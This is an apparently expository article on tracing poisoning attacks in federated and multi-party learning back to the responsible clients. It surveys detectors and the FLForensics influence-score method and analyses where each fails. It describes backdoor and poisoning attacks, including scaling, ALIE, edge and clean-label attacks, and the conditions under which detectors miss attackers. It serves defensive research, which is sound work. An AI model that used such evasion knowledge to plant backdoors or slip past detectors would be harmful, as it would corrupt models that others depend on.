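# Identifying malicious clients after the fact in federated and multi-party training

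## How joint training works and what an investigator can trace

Federated learning and secure multi-party training let several parties, such as phones, hospitals, banks or other companies, build one machine-learning model without showing each other their data. Because nobody can inspect anyone else's data, a dishonest party can feed in corrupted input (poisoning), and the damage may stay hidden until someone uses the finished model and gets a wrong answer. Traceback is the attempt to identify the party responsible from that wrong answer and whatever training records survive.

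### A federated round

In federated learning, each participant, or client, keeps its data and sends a server only changes to the model. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019), a survey of the field, breaks a round of training into five steps. The server picks some clients, they download the current model, and each trains it further on its own data. The server then combines the clients' changes and applies the result to the shared model before the next round begins.

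The notation here follows Jia, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, who built a traceback method named FLForensics. Write $w_t$ for the parameters of the shared, or global, model in round $t$. Client $i$ trains it into a local model $w_t^{(i)}$ and returns the difference, its model update $g_t^{(i)} = w_t^{(i)} - w_t$. The server then computes

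$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \alpha_t \cdot \mathrm{Agg}(g_t^{(1)}, g_t^{(2)}, \dots, g_t^{(n)})$$

where $\alpha_t$ is a learning rate and Agg is the aggregation rule. The popular rule, Federated Averaging, takes the mean. Suppose a model has a single parameter, now at 2.0, and three clients return +0.3, +0.1 and −0.1. With a learning rate of 1 the new value is 2.1. Nobody can read the three contributions back out of 2.1, so anyone who wants to know later who pushed which way must have kept the updates.

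Whether the server can keep each client's update depends on the system's design. *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* (2026), which proposes the detector FedMAST, assumes that the server sees every client's update but no raw data, and that each client has a stable pseudonym linking its updates across rounds. Some systems add secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only sums of updates. In the toy case, the server would learn only the total, +0.3. *FedAttr* (2026), a method for finding clients that trained on watermarked documents in breach of a licence, has to work from such sums.

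### Phones, hospitals and uneven data

Cross-device training runs across phones and other devices, while cross-silo training runs across organisations. Avent and colleagues estimate that a cross-device system may draw on up to ten billion devices. It selects between 50 and 5,000 of them per round, and each device will probably take part only once in a training task. The system has no identifiers for addressing individual clients. A cross-silo system typically has 2 to 100 named clients, most of which take part in every round. *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (2021) also gives a minimum of two organisations but describes dozens or hundreds as more usual. *FedP3E* (2025) gives hospitals, banks and research institutions as examples, each of which holds a large private dataset and takes part throughout training.

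Naming a culprit makes most sense in the cross-silo setting. One bad hospital among ten can do great harm, and it has a name and presumably a contract, whereas one bad phone among millions may not matter and may have no identity to attach a finding to. Experiments on traceback mostly resemble the cross-silo setting. Jia and colleagues, for example, simulate 100 clients, all of which take part in every round by default.

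Clients' data also differ in kind. Statisticians call data IID (independent and identically distributed) when every example is an independent draw from the same distribution. Let $P_i(x, y)$ be the distribution from which client $i$ draws an input $x$ with its label $y$. Federated data are non-IID when $P_i$ differs from one client to another, and Avent and colleagues sort the ways this can happen:

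- The labels occur in different proportions. Pictures of kangaroos come mostly from Australia.
- The inputs differ although the labelling rule is the same, as with two people's handwriting.
- The same label covers different-looking things. A parked car in winter has snow on it in some places only.
- The same input gets different labels, because people disagree about, say, the sentiment of a sentence.
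- Some clients simply hold far more data than others.

Real collections probably mix all of these, but most simulated ones reproduce only the first, by dividing an existing dataset by label. This matters when interpreting test results, because an honest client with many examples of one label pushes the model towards that label, as does an attacker who wants the model to output it.

### Secure multi-party training

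Secure multi-party computation (MPC) is a family of cryptographic protocols for computing on several parties' secret inputs while revealing only the result. Its basic tool is secret sharing. To share the number 7 among three servers, a data owner could send them 61, 92 and 54. Each number looks random by itself, but they add up to 207, and the last two digits, 07, are the secret. Servers can add and multiply such shares without reassembling the inputs, and they can train a model by combining many of these operations.

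*UTrace* (Rose, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) describes an arrangement in which many data owners split their datasets into secret shares held by a small number of servers, which do all the training. The trained model goes to its owners still in shares, and users send it private queries. Secrecy holds as long as an attacker controls few enough of the servers, usually a minority. Alternatively, participants can send encrypted material to protected hardware, a sealed area of a processor that can prove to them what program it is running. In 2019, Avent and colleagues judged that reliably securing such hardware against exploits was still an open problem.

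Neither technique checks whether the inputs are honest. *SafeNet* (Chaudhari, Jagielski and Oprea, 2022) points out that an MPC protocol faithfully executes the training computation, but an attacker can still tamper with that computation by poisoning its inputs. MPC does stop participants from submitting arbitrary updates, which a federated client can do because it runs its own training. In MPC, a data owner supplies only a dataset, and the servers do the training.

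### Kinds of poisoning

A malicious client can therefore corrupt its training examples and then follow the protocol, which is called data poisoning, or alter the update itself, which is called update poisoning. *Federated Art Chase* (2026), the report of an October 2026 tutorial in Paris, still lists both among the basic risks. Avent and colleagues treat data poisoning as a special case of update poisoning, since bad data produce a bad update, and note that nobody knows how much of what an attacker can do by forging an update is also possible by poisoning data. An attacker can also combine the two, as in the scaling attack, where a malicious client trains on poisoned examples and then multiplies its update by some factor before sending it.

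An untargeted attack severely reduces the model's overall accuracy, which someone is likely to notice. A targeted attack makes the model give an attacker-chosen answer (the target label) to attacker-chosen inputs (the target inputs) but leaves it accurate on everything else, so ordinary testing may well miss it. Often the target inputs are any that carry a trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of a photograph, and the attack is then called a backdoor. *Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a yellow sticker that makes a model read stop signs as speed limits. Other targeted attacks need no trigger, such as the edge attack, which adds training examples unlike the usual data, all with the wrong label, so the model learns to misclassify similar inputs.

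Researchers measure an attack's strength by its attack success rate, the share of target inputs to which the model gives the target label. The rate was 68% in Jia and colleagues' default scaling attack on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes.

Poisoned examples also differ in how they are labelled. Mislabelled (or "dirty-label") poison gives an input a plainly wrong label, such as a stop sign labelled as a speed limit sign. Clean-label poison keeps the correct label and changes the input slightly, so that a person checking the data would notice nothing wrong. Rose and colleagues found their two clean-label attacks the hardest to trace, which they attribute to how closely the poison resembles legitimate data.

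### Starting from one wrong output

An investigation typically begins after all the defences have failed, when the model is in use and a user or an automatic check finds an input $x$ that the model mislabels as $y$. This misclassification event is the first piece of evidence, and the training record is the second. Jia and colleagues have the server save the global model and every client's update once every ten rounds, and call each saved round a checkpoint. For CIFAR-10, with 100 clients and 150 checkpoints, the record takes up about 15 gigabytes.

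In MPC, the record has to replace training data that may no longer exist, because privacy law can require owners to delete the data after training. Rose and colleagues instead store compressed gradients (a gradient is the direction in which an example pushes the parameters) and saved models, all in secret-shared form. An investigator also needs assurance that the record belongs to the suspect model. *Holding Secrets Accountable* (2024) addresses this with Arc, a framework that uses short cryptographic receipts to link the training, the model's later outputs and the audit.

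A single wrong output is weak evidence of poisoning, because models make ordinary mistakes and an attacker can also fool a clean model with a specially crafted input. The investigator therefore first has to establish that poisoning took place. The report of the wrong output could also be malicious. Rose and colleagues assume that reporters are honest, but they acknowledge that a user might submit an event to incriminate a particular data owner.

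### From poisoned examples to parties

Work on this problem began in centralised training, where one organisation holds all the data. Shan and colleagues introduced the poison traceback problem, which is to find the training examples that caused a given misclassification. Scoring examples one at a time worked badly, because poisoned examples act as a group and each contributes little. The influence function, a standard method of this kind, stayed below 69% on both precision (the share of flagged examples that are really poisoned) and recall (the share of poisoned examples that get flagged) in a CIFAR-10 test.

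Their own method works by elimination. For each training example it computes a gradient that approximates how the model would change without that example, and it sorts the examples into two clusters by these gradients. Then it tests whether a cluster $D_1$ is innocent. It adjusts the model $F$ so that it behaves as if it had learned nothing from $D_1$, while keeping its answers on the rest of the data, and calls the result $F^-$. The cluster is innocent if

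$$\ell(F(x), y) \geq \ell(F^-(x), y)$$

where the loss $\ell$ is low when the model is confident in the wrong label $y$. In other words, the model makes the mistake just as confidently without $D_1$ as with it. The method discards innocent clusters and splits what remains, until it can find nothing more to discard. Across six kinds of attack on image and malware classifiers, precision was at least 98.4% and recall at least 96.8%. The poison it missed in one backdoor attack hardly mattered: removing those examples lowered the attack's success by 0.08 percentage points, against 1.02 for a random set of poison of the same size.

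These are strong results, but they identify examples, not clients, and Shan and colleagues note that tracing an example to its source requires logs of where each one came from. Even with perfect logs, an investigator must still decide which clients to accuse. For example, ten hospitals might contribute 1,000 scans each, and a method might flag 60 of the 10,000. Hospital A, the attacker, supplied 30 of the flagged scans, hospital B supplied 12, hospital C supplied 7, and the other seven hospitals supplied 11 between them. One natural rule is to accuse any hospital whose scans were flagged at a higher rate than the overall 0.6%. This catches A at 3%, but also implicates two of the nine innocent hospitals, B at 1.2% and C at 0.7%. A stricter rule would clear B and C, but it would also miss an attacker who had spread the same 30 scans over several accomplices.

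Jia and colleagues used this rule to decide which clients were malicious with Shan's method, and gave it the advantage of seeing the clients' private data. In the CIFAR-10 scaling attack, it caught all 20 malicious clients but also accused 10 of the 80 honest ones. The non-IID data made the test harder than the method's original setting, but the errors are the kind we would expect from the hospital example. A client that forges its update directly may also have no poisoned examples to find.

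For MPC, Lycklama, Küchler and colleagues (2022) made an early move to tracing parties rather than training examples. The audits in *Cryptographic Auditing for Collaborative Learning* are meant to trace a fault to whoever was responsible. Rose and colleagues add a privacy reason to stop at the party level, since publishing a score for each example could reveal whose records were in the training set. FLForensics, described in its paper as the first such method for federated learning, works from the clients' updates and never handles examples. All these methods identify a participant, but in Jia and colleagues' threat model the attacker may have taken over a genuine client, so a correctly identified hospital could still be a victim.

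### Measuring a traceback

Take ten clients, A to J, of which A and B are malicious, and suppose a method names A and C.

| Measure | What it counts | Result here |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate (TPR) | malicious clients caught | 1 of 2, or 50% |
| False negative rate (FNR) | malicious clients missed | 1 of 2, or 50% |
| False positive rate (FPR) | honest clients wrongly named | 1 of 8, or 12.5% |
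| Detection accuracy | clients of either kind classified correctly | 8 of 10, or 80% |

Detection accuracy is the least informative of these metrics. A method that flags no clients would also score 80% here, as it would in Jia and colleagues' default experiments, where 20 of the 100 clients are malicious. The FPR matters most if an accusation can end a contract or start a lawsuit.

Many methods score each client and flag those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attackers but also flags more innocent clients, so a fair comparison measures each method's true positive rate (TPR) at the same false positive rate (FPR). Rose and colleagues use an FPR of 0.1%. They train clean models, score the clients on the models' ordinary mistakes, and set the threshold so that one score in a thousand exceeds it. With ten clients, 100 mistakes give the thousand scores. If the threshold is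 3.0 and two malicious clients score 3.4 and 2.6, only the first is caught, and the TPR is 50%. Because the threshold is set on clean models, the actual FPR can be higher under attack. In one backdoor experiment with a single malicious client, a rival method wrongly flagged 2.5% of honest clients at a threshold set this way.

Two further measures apply when a method only ranks clients by suspicion. The reciprocal rank is one divided by the position of the first malicious client. Average precision is calculated by taking the share of clients down to each malicious client's position who are malicious, then averaging these shares. If the malicious clients A and B rank first and fourth, the reciprocal rank is 1 and the average precision is (1/1 + 2/4)/2 = 0.75. If they rank second and fourth in a second investigation, both figures are 0.5. Across the two investigations, the mean reciprocal rank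 is 0.75 and the mean average precision is 0.625. By comparison, randomly ordering ten clients, one of them malicious, gives a mean reciprocal rank of about 0.29.

A method can rank malicious data owners highly and still fail to accuse them. Rose and colleagues spread a clean-label attack named Witches' Brew over four of ten data owners. Their method ranked a malicious owner first every time, with a mean average precision of 0.91, but accused none of the four at the 0.1% threshold.

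## Naming clients whose updates look abnormal

A server that keeps its clients' updates can search them for attacks that no user has noticed yet. To plant a backdoor, a malicious client has to change the model in a way that honest training would not, and it does this through the updates it sends the server in each round of the attack. Those updates should therefore differ from other clients' updates or from the client's own earlier ones. If they do, the server can look for the difference during training, before the model does any harm, or afterwards in the stored updates. The search needs no target input and no access to anyone's data.

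### Forecasting the next update

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *FLDetector*, looked for inconsistency over time. They treat an update as a gradient, which client $i$ computes on its own data at the current model. If the data stay the same, the gradient changes between rounds only because the model has moved:

$$g_t^{(i)} = g_{t-1}^{(i)} + H_t^{(i)}\,(w_t - w_{t-1})$$

Here $H_t^{(i)}$, the Hessian, measures curvature, meaning how fast the gradient changes as the parameters move. The server cannot compute it without the client's data. It instead estimates a single curvature for all clients from the last ten rounds of changes in the global model and in the combined update. FLDetector then works in four steps:

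1. It forecasts each client's update by adding the estimated curvature times the model's movement to the client's previous update.
2. It measures the distance between the forecast and the update that arrived, and divides by the sum of all clients' distances in that round.
3. It averages this figure over ten rounds to get a suspicion score.
4. It tests whether the scores form more than one cluster. If so, it splits the clients into two groups and accuses the group with the higher average score.

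Suppose a one-parameter model moves from 2.0 to 2.1 and the estimated curvature is 2, so the forecast for each client is its last gradient plus 0.2. Client A last sent −0.60, so its forecast is −0.40. It now sends −0.39, a miss of 0.01. Client B misses by 0.03. Client C last sent −0.50, so its forecast is −0.30, but it now sends −0.76, a miss of 0.46. The misses total 0.50, of which A accounts for 2%, B for 6% and C for 92%.

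In the original experiments, 28% of the clients were malicious. On FEMNIST, a handwriting dataset with 300 writers as clients, FLDetector caught every malicious client under four attacks and four aggregation rules, with a false positive rate between 0 and 20%. On CIFAR-10, where the server combined updates by taking medians, removing the accused clients and restarting training cut the scaling attack's success rate from 91.2% to 2.4%. In another test, attackers alternated 50 rounds of poisoning with 50 rounds of honest training. Their scores rose when each attack began and fell back to the level of honest clients when it stopped, so a later search would have to cover the rounds in which they attacked.

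The idea is still in use. *When Clients Are Orchestrated* (2026) applies the same forecast but estimates the curvature separately for each client.

### Comparing a client with its own past

Some honest clients always send unusual updates because their data are unusual. *FLTracer* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tries to avoid accusing them by checking whether a client's updates have changed. It first finds clients whose feature-extracting layers correlate poorly with the typical pattern in the current round. It then compares each of them with a reference pattern averaged from that client's earlier rounds.

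The comparison uses a Kalman filter, a standard tracking method that predicts a quantity's next value from its last value and a model of how it normally changes. FLTracer tracks each client's distance from its own reference pattern, layer by layer, and three rounds of updates are enough to fit the model. It accuses a candidate whose distance suddenly departs far from the forecast, but usually clears one that has been equally abnormal in earlier rounds. FLTracer looks for sign-flipping and other cruder attacks without the filter, by comparing clients within a round.

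On non-IID data, the reported TPR averages 96.88% and the FPR 2.67% across 57 combinations of dataset, model and attack. For backdoors alone, the figures are 99.13% and 2.29%.

These rates apply to verdicts that last for one round, after which a wrongly flagged client can rejoin. Naming a culprit requires a rule for combining verdicts across rounds. If false alarms occurred at random at a rate of 2.67% per round, an honest client would have a 93% chance of being flagged at least once in 100 rounds, so a single flag could not justify an accusation. An honest client whose data change suddenly also risks being flagged. Zhang, Liu and colleagues choose to exclude such clients rather than risk admitting poisoned updates.

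### When the server sees only sums

Both methods need individual updates, which secure aggregation hides. *FedGT* (Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues, 2025) adapts group testing, which finds a few infected people by testing pooled samples. The server puts clients into overlapping groups, sees only each group's combined model, and tests that model for signs of poisoning. It then works out which clients, if malicious, would best explain the results.

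A small example in FedGT has five clients. Group 1 holds clients 1, 2 and 4, and group 2 holds clients 2, 3 and 5. If only group 1 tests positive and the tests are reliable, clients 2, 3 and 5 are innocent, and the culprit is client 1, client 4 or both. If both groups test positive, client 2 alone would explain it, but so would clients 1 and 3 together. More groups would settle more cases. Real tests are also sometimes wrong, so FedGT uses decoding methods from error-correcting codes, which recover a message from a noisy signal. One version of the decoder keeps false accusations low but misses more malicious clients, and the other does the reverse.

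This reduces clients' privacy. By combining group sums, the server may be able to work out the sum for a set of clients smaller than any group. In the five-client example, it cannot isolate the sum of fewer than three clients, so each client has the privacy of a secure sum over three clients instead of five. Groups of one would expose each client's update to the server, as in ordinary federated learning, while putting all clients in a single group would make identification impossible. FedGT is meant for cross-silo systems of up to 50 clients.

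### Two detectors from 2026

FedMAST, the detector in *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces*, is based on the observation that attackers who hide one symptom tend to produce another. It computes 22 features of each update, such as its length, its direction and the share of the change in the last layers, and derives three scores from them. The first compares the update with others in the round, and the second compares it with updates accepted earlier. The third examines pairs of features that are hard to disguise together. For example, an attacker may keep the total change small, but only by concentrating it in the late layers. FedMAST normally rejects an update if two of the three scores exceed their thresholds. It can also reject an update based on a separate measure of slow drift over the client's successive appearances.

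The test had 100 clients, ten of them sampled in each of 200 rounds on CIFAR-10. Across six backdoor attacks, FedMAST accepted at most 7.7% of malicious updates, and attack success averaged 1.51%. It also rejected between 4.2% and 23.8% of honest updates. These errors fell repeatedly on the same clients. Five of them had 69.2% of their honest updates rejected, compared with 13.5% overall. This is tolerable if the defence only leaves out updates. If rejections are used to accuse clients, it is worse than random error, because the case against those five would look stronger with every round.

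In each round, *FedSurrogate* (Abacha, Teo and colleagues, 2026) picks the five layers where clients' updates point in the most varied directions, clusters the clients on those layers alone, and provisionally trusts the largest cluster. It then moves some clients into or out of the trusted group based on a second score, averaged over all rounds so far. Finally, the server replaces the suspicious layers of each accused client with those of a similar trusted client.

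In tests with 20 clients, four of them malicious, FedSurrogate had a TPR of 98.8% to 100% and an FPR of 1.1% to 9.1% across four image datasets and three attacks. An attack that poisons only the layers most important to the backdoor raised the FPR to 16.4% on CIFAR-10. The method also needs more than a slim honest majority, since the backdoor worked 75% of the time when 45% of the clients were malicious. The paper describes a high second score as a sign of honesty, but its algorithm demotes the highest scorers and rescues the lowest, so it's worth checking the published code before reimplementing the method.

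### Running a detector on a stored record

All five methods were built to run during training, but most could in principle run later, if the server has kept the right things.

| Method | What a later search would need |
|---|---|
| FLDetector | Every client's updates, and the global models, from consecutive rounds |
| FLTracer | Every client's updates from consecutive rounds |
| FedGT | Sums for overlapping groups, which the server must set up before training |
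| FedMAST | Every update in each round, under stable pseudonyms, plus a history of accepted updates |
| FedSurrogate | Every update in whichever rounds the server saved |

FLDetector needs the most complete record. With its usual ten-round windows, one full score uses 21 consecutive global models and a client's last 11 updates. The record that Jia and colleagues keep for FLForensics holds only every tenth round, so it would not be enough for FLDetector, and saving every round would make it about ten times as large. FedSurrogate is best suited to a record with gaps like this, because it clusters one round at a time and its running score is an average over the rounds processed so far.

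However, error rates measured during training may not hold when clients are identified after the fact. A live detector drops suspicious updates, so honest clients keep training from a mostly clean model. The record of a successful attack includes updates that honest clients computed from a poisoned model.

### Clients that poison their data and follow the protocol

FLDetector relies on the assumption that malicious clients make up their updates while honest clients compute them. But a data poisoner also computes its updates, by training on a fixed dataset that contains poison, and the forecasting equation above holds for any fixed dataset, clean or poisoned. Jia and colleagues conclude that FLDetector fundamentally cannot detect such an attack.

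The same equation helps to explain why the scaling attack was easy to catch in 2022, when the attackers multiplied their updates by 100. The server forecasts such a client's update by adding the ordinary curvature term to the previous update, but the actual update changes by about 100 times that term. With a factor of 1, the discrepancy disappears and the scaling attack becomes plain data poisoning. The discrepancy should also shrink if the server estimates curvature separately for each client, since the estimate would then include any constant factor.

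Jia and colleagues tested FLDetector with a factor of 1. They also tested it against the edge attack, in which malicious clients again train faithfully on bad data, and "a little is enough" (ALIE), in which attackers craft updates that stay within a normal-looking range. As in their other experiments, 20 of the 100 clients were malicious, or 8 of 40 on ImageNet-Fruits. The table gives the share of clients that FLDetector classified correctly.

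| Dataset | Scaling | ALIE | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 40% | 0% | 16% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 87% | 0% | 39% |
| MNIST | 96% | 0% | 16% |
| Sentiment140 (tweets) | 2% | 1% | 8% |
| ImageNet-Fruits | 47.5% | 7.5% | 75% |

Accusing nobody would give 80% accuracy, and FLDetector beat that in only two of the fifteen cases. Its 96% accuracy on MNIST shows that it can sometimes catch a faithful poisoner, so the theoretical objection is a little too strong as a prediction. But on CIFAR-10 under the edge attack, it missed all 20 malicious clients and accused 64 of the 80 honest ones.

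The zeros are stranger, because FLDetector can get every client wrong only by separating the two groups perfectly and then labelling the honest one malicious. Presumably the crafted updates were steadier from round to round than the honest ones, so a high mismatch would indicate an honest client. Yet in the original CIFAR-10 experiments, with the same degree of non-IID data, FLDetector missed only two of 28 ALIE attackers when the server took medians. Jia and colleagues used plain averaging, with which Zhang, Cao and colleagues had already found FLDetector less accurate. FLDetector's forecast also assumes that a client takes one gradient step per round on all its data, whereas ordinary local training takes many steps on small random batches. No one has shown that either difference caused the zeros. A later paper, *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025), also criticizes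 existing detectors for often misclassifying honest clients, especially when targeted and untargeted attacks occur together.

This objection applies less to methods that compare clients with one another, because poisoned data can produce an unusual update even when the client computes it faithfully. FedGT was designed for data poisoned before training begins. FedSurrogate's results are harder to interpret because its malicious clients made five passes over their data in each round while its honest clients made two, so the method may have partly detected the extra training.

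### Malicious from the first round

Comparing a client's updates with its own earlier ones can reveal whether the client changed, and when. If an attacker took over a genuine hospital halfway through training, this dates the break-in and suggests that the hospital was a victim. If a client poisoned its data before round 1 and never altered them, it has no honest updates to compare with later ones.

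FLTracer's backdoor results come from the favourable case, in which the attackers behaved honestly for 200 rounds, until the model had converged, and only then began attacking. Against BadNets, a backdoor attack that poisons training data, the TPR was between 98% and 100%. The untargeted attacks started at the beginning of training, and one of them, which relabels training examples, was the hardest to catch on CIFAR-10, with a TPR of 67.5% on one model and 75% on another. This gap only suggests that late attacks are easier to detect, because the two attacks differ in more than their timing and FLTracer detects them using different features.

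FedMAST's main experiments also started with a stored history of 50 rounds without any attack. *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* reports one run without this history, in which a malicious client amplified its updates from round 1. FedMAST accepted the malicious updates in the first two rounds, while it was still building a history, and rejected all 98 that followed. But amplified updates stand out from other clients' updates in any round. Against a stealthier attack, which aligns each layer of the malicious update with the honest direction, removing FedMAST's history cut the share of malicious updates it caught from 99.7% to 67.5%.

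## Scoring each contributor's influence on a wrong output

A client that poisons its data but otherwise follows the protocol may send updates that look ordinary. For the attack to work, those updates must still move the model towards the attacker's answer. An investigator can therefore score each client's influence by taking one input that the finished model got wrong and using the training record to work out which clients' updates made that wrong answer more likely.

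Scoring influence on a specific wrong output helps honest clients with unusual data. A hospital with rare patients may look odd in every round without having contributed to the error under investigation. However, the search can't start until someone finds a wrong output, and it covers only the attack behind that output.

In *Using Influence Functions to Unlearn Poisons*, Li, Li and colleagues tried to trace a model's behaviour on a single poisoned test example back to its training data. They used influence functions, which estimate how a finished model would change without some of its data. Even EK-FAC, one of the most advanced versions, could not reliably attribute the behaviour to the poisoning of specific subsets of the training data. A client's dataset is such a subset, so influence functions may also fail to identify a malicious client. FLForensics and UTrace, by contrast, use a record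 of the training as well as the finished model.

### From a wrong answer to a score

FLForensics, which Jia and colleagues presented at NeurIPS 2025, measures the error with the cross-entropy loss $\ell(x, y; w)$, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model with parameters $w$ gives to label $y$ for input $x$. If $y$ is the wrong label, the loss is 4.6 when the model gives it a probability of 1% and 0.1 when the probability is 90%. A successful attack lowers this loss during training, and the score divides responsibility for the decrease among the clients.

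When the server moves the model from $w_t$ to $w_{t+1}$, a first-order Taylor expansion approximates the new loss:

$$\ell(x, y; w_{t+1}) \approx \ell(x, y; w_t) + \nabla\ell(x, y; w_t)^\top (w_{t+1} - w_t)$$

Here $\nabla\ell$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters. Adding up these equations over all $R$ rounds cancels the intermediate losses and leaves the total fall:

$$\ell(x, y; w_0) - \ell(x, y; w_R) \approx -\sum_{t=0}^{R-1} \nabla\ell(x, y; w_t)^\top (w_{t+1} - w_t)$$

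To find client $i$'s part in this, FLForensics replaces the model's actual movement with $\alpha_t g_t^{(i)}$, the movement it would have made if client $i$ had been the only participant. The client's influence score is

$$s_i = -\sum_{t \in \Omega,\; i \in C_t} \alpha_t \nabla\ell(x, y; w_t)^\top g_t^{(i)}$$

where $\Omega$ is the set of checkpoints and $C_t$ the set of clients that took part in round $t$. A positive score means that the client's updates lowered the loss and so pushed the model towards the wrong answer. A negative score means that they pushed it away.

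Under Federated Averaging with every client taking part, scoring each client as if it were the only participant does not change the ranking, because the model moves by the mean of $n$ updates and each client's real share is therefore $s_i/n$. A rule such as the median may ignore a client's update entirely, so under such a rule the score shows which way the client pushed, not whether the push had any effect. The direction of the push may be more useful for identifying a culprit.

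In their experiments, Jia and colleagues also rescale every update to length 1 before scoring it, so only its direction counts. This helps explain why scaling their updates didn't help malicious clients avoid detection. They used factors between 0.5 and 40, and at each of the five factors tested, FLForensics flagged every malicious client and no honest ones. The rescaling also ties the score less closely to the loss, because a tiny update and an enormous one in the same direction get the same score.

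### Honest clients that push towards the same label

Suppose the attacker wants the model to classify stop signs with a yellow sticker as speed limit signs. An honest client whose photographs are mostly of speed limit signs also pushes the model towards that label for nearly any input, including a stop sign with a sticker. Its influence score $s_i$ is therefore high, and the score alone cannot distinguish the client from a poisoner.

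FLForensics deals with this by computing a control score, $s'_i$, using the same formula and label $y$ but an input $x'$ that the attacker did not target. An honest client with many training examples labelled $y$ pushes both inputs towards $y$, so both its scores are high. A malicious client has a high $s_i$ and a low $s'_i$, since its poison works only on target inputs. Other honest clients score low on both.

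The control input can be a genuine example of the target label. The server may have no such example, so FLForensics uses noise by default, either an image of random pixels or a random tweet of the same length as the misclassified one. The choice made little difference in tests. On Sentiment140, a genuine input reduced the FPR from 2.5% to 1.3% under the scaling attack and from 3.8% to 1.3% under the edge attack. On CIFAR-10 under the edge attack, a genuine input led to one extra false accusation.

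### From two scores to a list of names

Each client is now a point with coordinates $(s_i, s'_i)$, and FLForensics sorts the points as follows:

1. It divides each score by the range of that score across all clients, so that neither dominates the distances between points.
2. It groups the points with HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that finds dense groups without needing to know how many there are and leaves isolated points as outliers.
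3. It treats every cluster with a positive average $s_i$ as suspect.
4. It divides each suspect cluster's total $s'_i$ by its total $s_i$, and computes the same ratio for all the suspect clusters pooled together. The pooled ratio is the threshold.
5. It accuses every client in a suspect cluster whose ratio is at or below the threshold, and every outlier whose own ratio is.

A model with two parameters shows how this works. At a single checkpoint with $\alpha = 1$, let $\nabla\ell(x) = (-3, -1)$ for the target input and $\nabla\ell(x') = (0, -1)$ for the control input. Raising the first parameter makes label $y$ more likely only for the target input, while raising the second makes it more likely for both. Three clients send updates, and for simplicity each forms its own cluster.

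| Client | Update | $s_i$ | $s'_i$ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | (1, 0) | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Honest, rich in label $y$ | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Honest, few examples of $y$ | (0, −1) | −1 | −1 | not suspect |

The malicious client's influence score is $-[(-3)(1) + (-1)(0)] = 3$, and the other clients' scores are calculated the same way. The two clients with positive scores have a pooled ratio of $(0 + 1)/(3 + 1) = 1/4$, and only the malicious client has a ratio below that.

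Using a ratio also helps when the server samples clients. A client that takes part in more of the saved rounds accumulates a larger $s_i$, but its $s'_i$ grows too, so the ratio stays about the same.

The published rule for outliers doesn't require an outlier's $s_i$ to be positive. A client with scores of −1 and 2 has a ratio of −2, which is below any positive threshold, so the algorithm would label it malicious even though it pushed the model away from the wrong answer. Implementations of FLForensics should add a check that $s_i$ is positive.

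### The threshold always accuses someone

Write $S_j$ and $S'_j$ for the total influence and control scores of suspect cluster $j$ before any rescaling, and $r_j = S'_j / S_j$ for its ratio. The threshold $\tau$ is then

$$\tau = \frac{\sum_j S'_j}{\sum_j S_j} = \sum_j \frac{S_j}{\sum_k S_k}\, r_j$$

Every $S_j$ is positive, so the fractions in front of the ratios are positive and sum to one, which makes the threshold a weighted average of the clusters' ratios. At least one ratio must be at or below this average, so whenever a cluster has positive average influence, FLForensics flags at least one client as malicious, even if nobody attacked. If the malicious client is removed from the example, the label-rich client is the only suspect. Its ratio and the threshold are both 1, so the algorithm flags it.

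The averaging can also cause the method to miss attackers. Suppose the malicious clients form two clusters with total scores of (30, 0) and (30, 6), and no honest cluster is suspect. The threshold is 6/60, or 0.1. The second cluster's ratio is 0.2, which is above the threshold, so it is not flagged. An honest cluster rich in the target label would have raised the average enough to flag both.

Since the main algorithm cannot rule out an attack, Jia and colleagues add a separate test. They check whether every suspect cluster's ratio lies between a chosen constant, 0.2 in their experiment, and its reciprocal, 5. If so, the clients influenced the misclassified input and the control input in much the same way, and the test classifies the error as ordinary. In the example, the malicious client's ratio of 0 falls outside the range, which indicates an attack. Without that client, the only ratio is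 1, so the investigation stops.

The method correctly sorted 96% of 50 misclassified target inputs and 98% of 50 ordinary errors. That is a good result, but the number of false alarms in practice depends on how rare attacks are. Suppose 100 of 10,000 reported errors come from attacks. At these rates, the test would flag 96 of those and 198 of the 9,900 ordinary errors, so about two in three investigations would start from an ordinary mistake and probably lead to an honest client being accused. The 2% false-alarm rate is also a rough estimate, since one wrong answer in 50 is compatible with a true rate as high as about 10%.

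Jia and colleagues leave to future work whether somebody could deliberately craft the misclassified input. The input's gradient determines every client's score, so a malicious reporter might look for an input whose gradient aligns with an honest client's updates.

### What the theorems assume

Jia and colleagues support the method with three theorems, for which they make these assumptions:

- At every checkpoint, any malicious client's update, applied alone, would leave the loss on the target input at least as low as any honest client's update would. It would also leave the loss on the control input at least as high.
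- Both losses change linearly with the parameters near the current model.
- An honest client rich in the target label would lower the loss on the target input at least as far as other honest clients would.
- Every client takes part in every saved round, and the control input is a genuine example of the target label.

It follows that malicious clients and label-rich honest clients both have influence scores at least as high as those of the remaining honest clients, and that the gap $s'_i - s_i$ is no larger for a malicious client than for any honest one.

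The proofs use linearity to turn each comparison of losses into a comparison of the products $\nabla\ell^\top g_t^{(i)}$, then add those up over the checkpoints to get the scores. In effect, they show that if malicious clients push harder towards the wrong answer in every saved round, they push harder in total. That condition assumes much of what an investigator would like to find out. The inequalities also permit ties, so they do not show that the clusters separate or that the threshold falls between them.

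Jia and colleagues conclude from the gaps that if two clients both have positive influence scores, the malicious one has the lower ratio. This conclusion needs a further condition, because it can fail when control scores are negative. A malicious client with scores of (10, −1) and an honest one with (1, −1) satisfy the theorem about gaps, but their ratios are −0.1 and −1, so the honest client looks more suspicious. The problem does not arise for the label-rich honest clients the ratio was designed to clear, whose control scores should be well above zero.

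The experiments also depart from the assumptions, and Jia and colleagues acknowledge that real systems will too. The default control input is noise, and rescaling updates to length 1 can reverse a comparison that held for the original updates. The main evidence for the method is therefore its measured accuracy.

### Results with 100 clients

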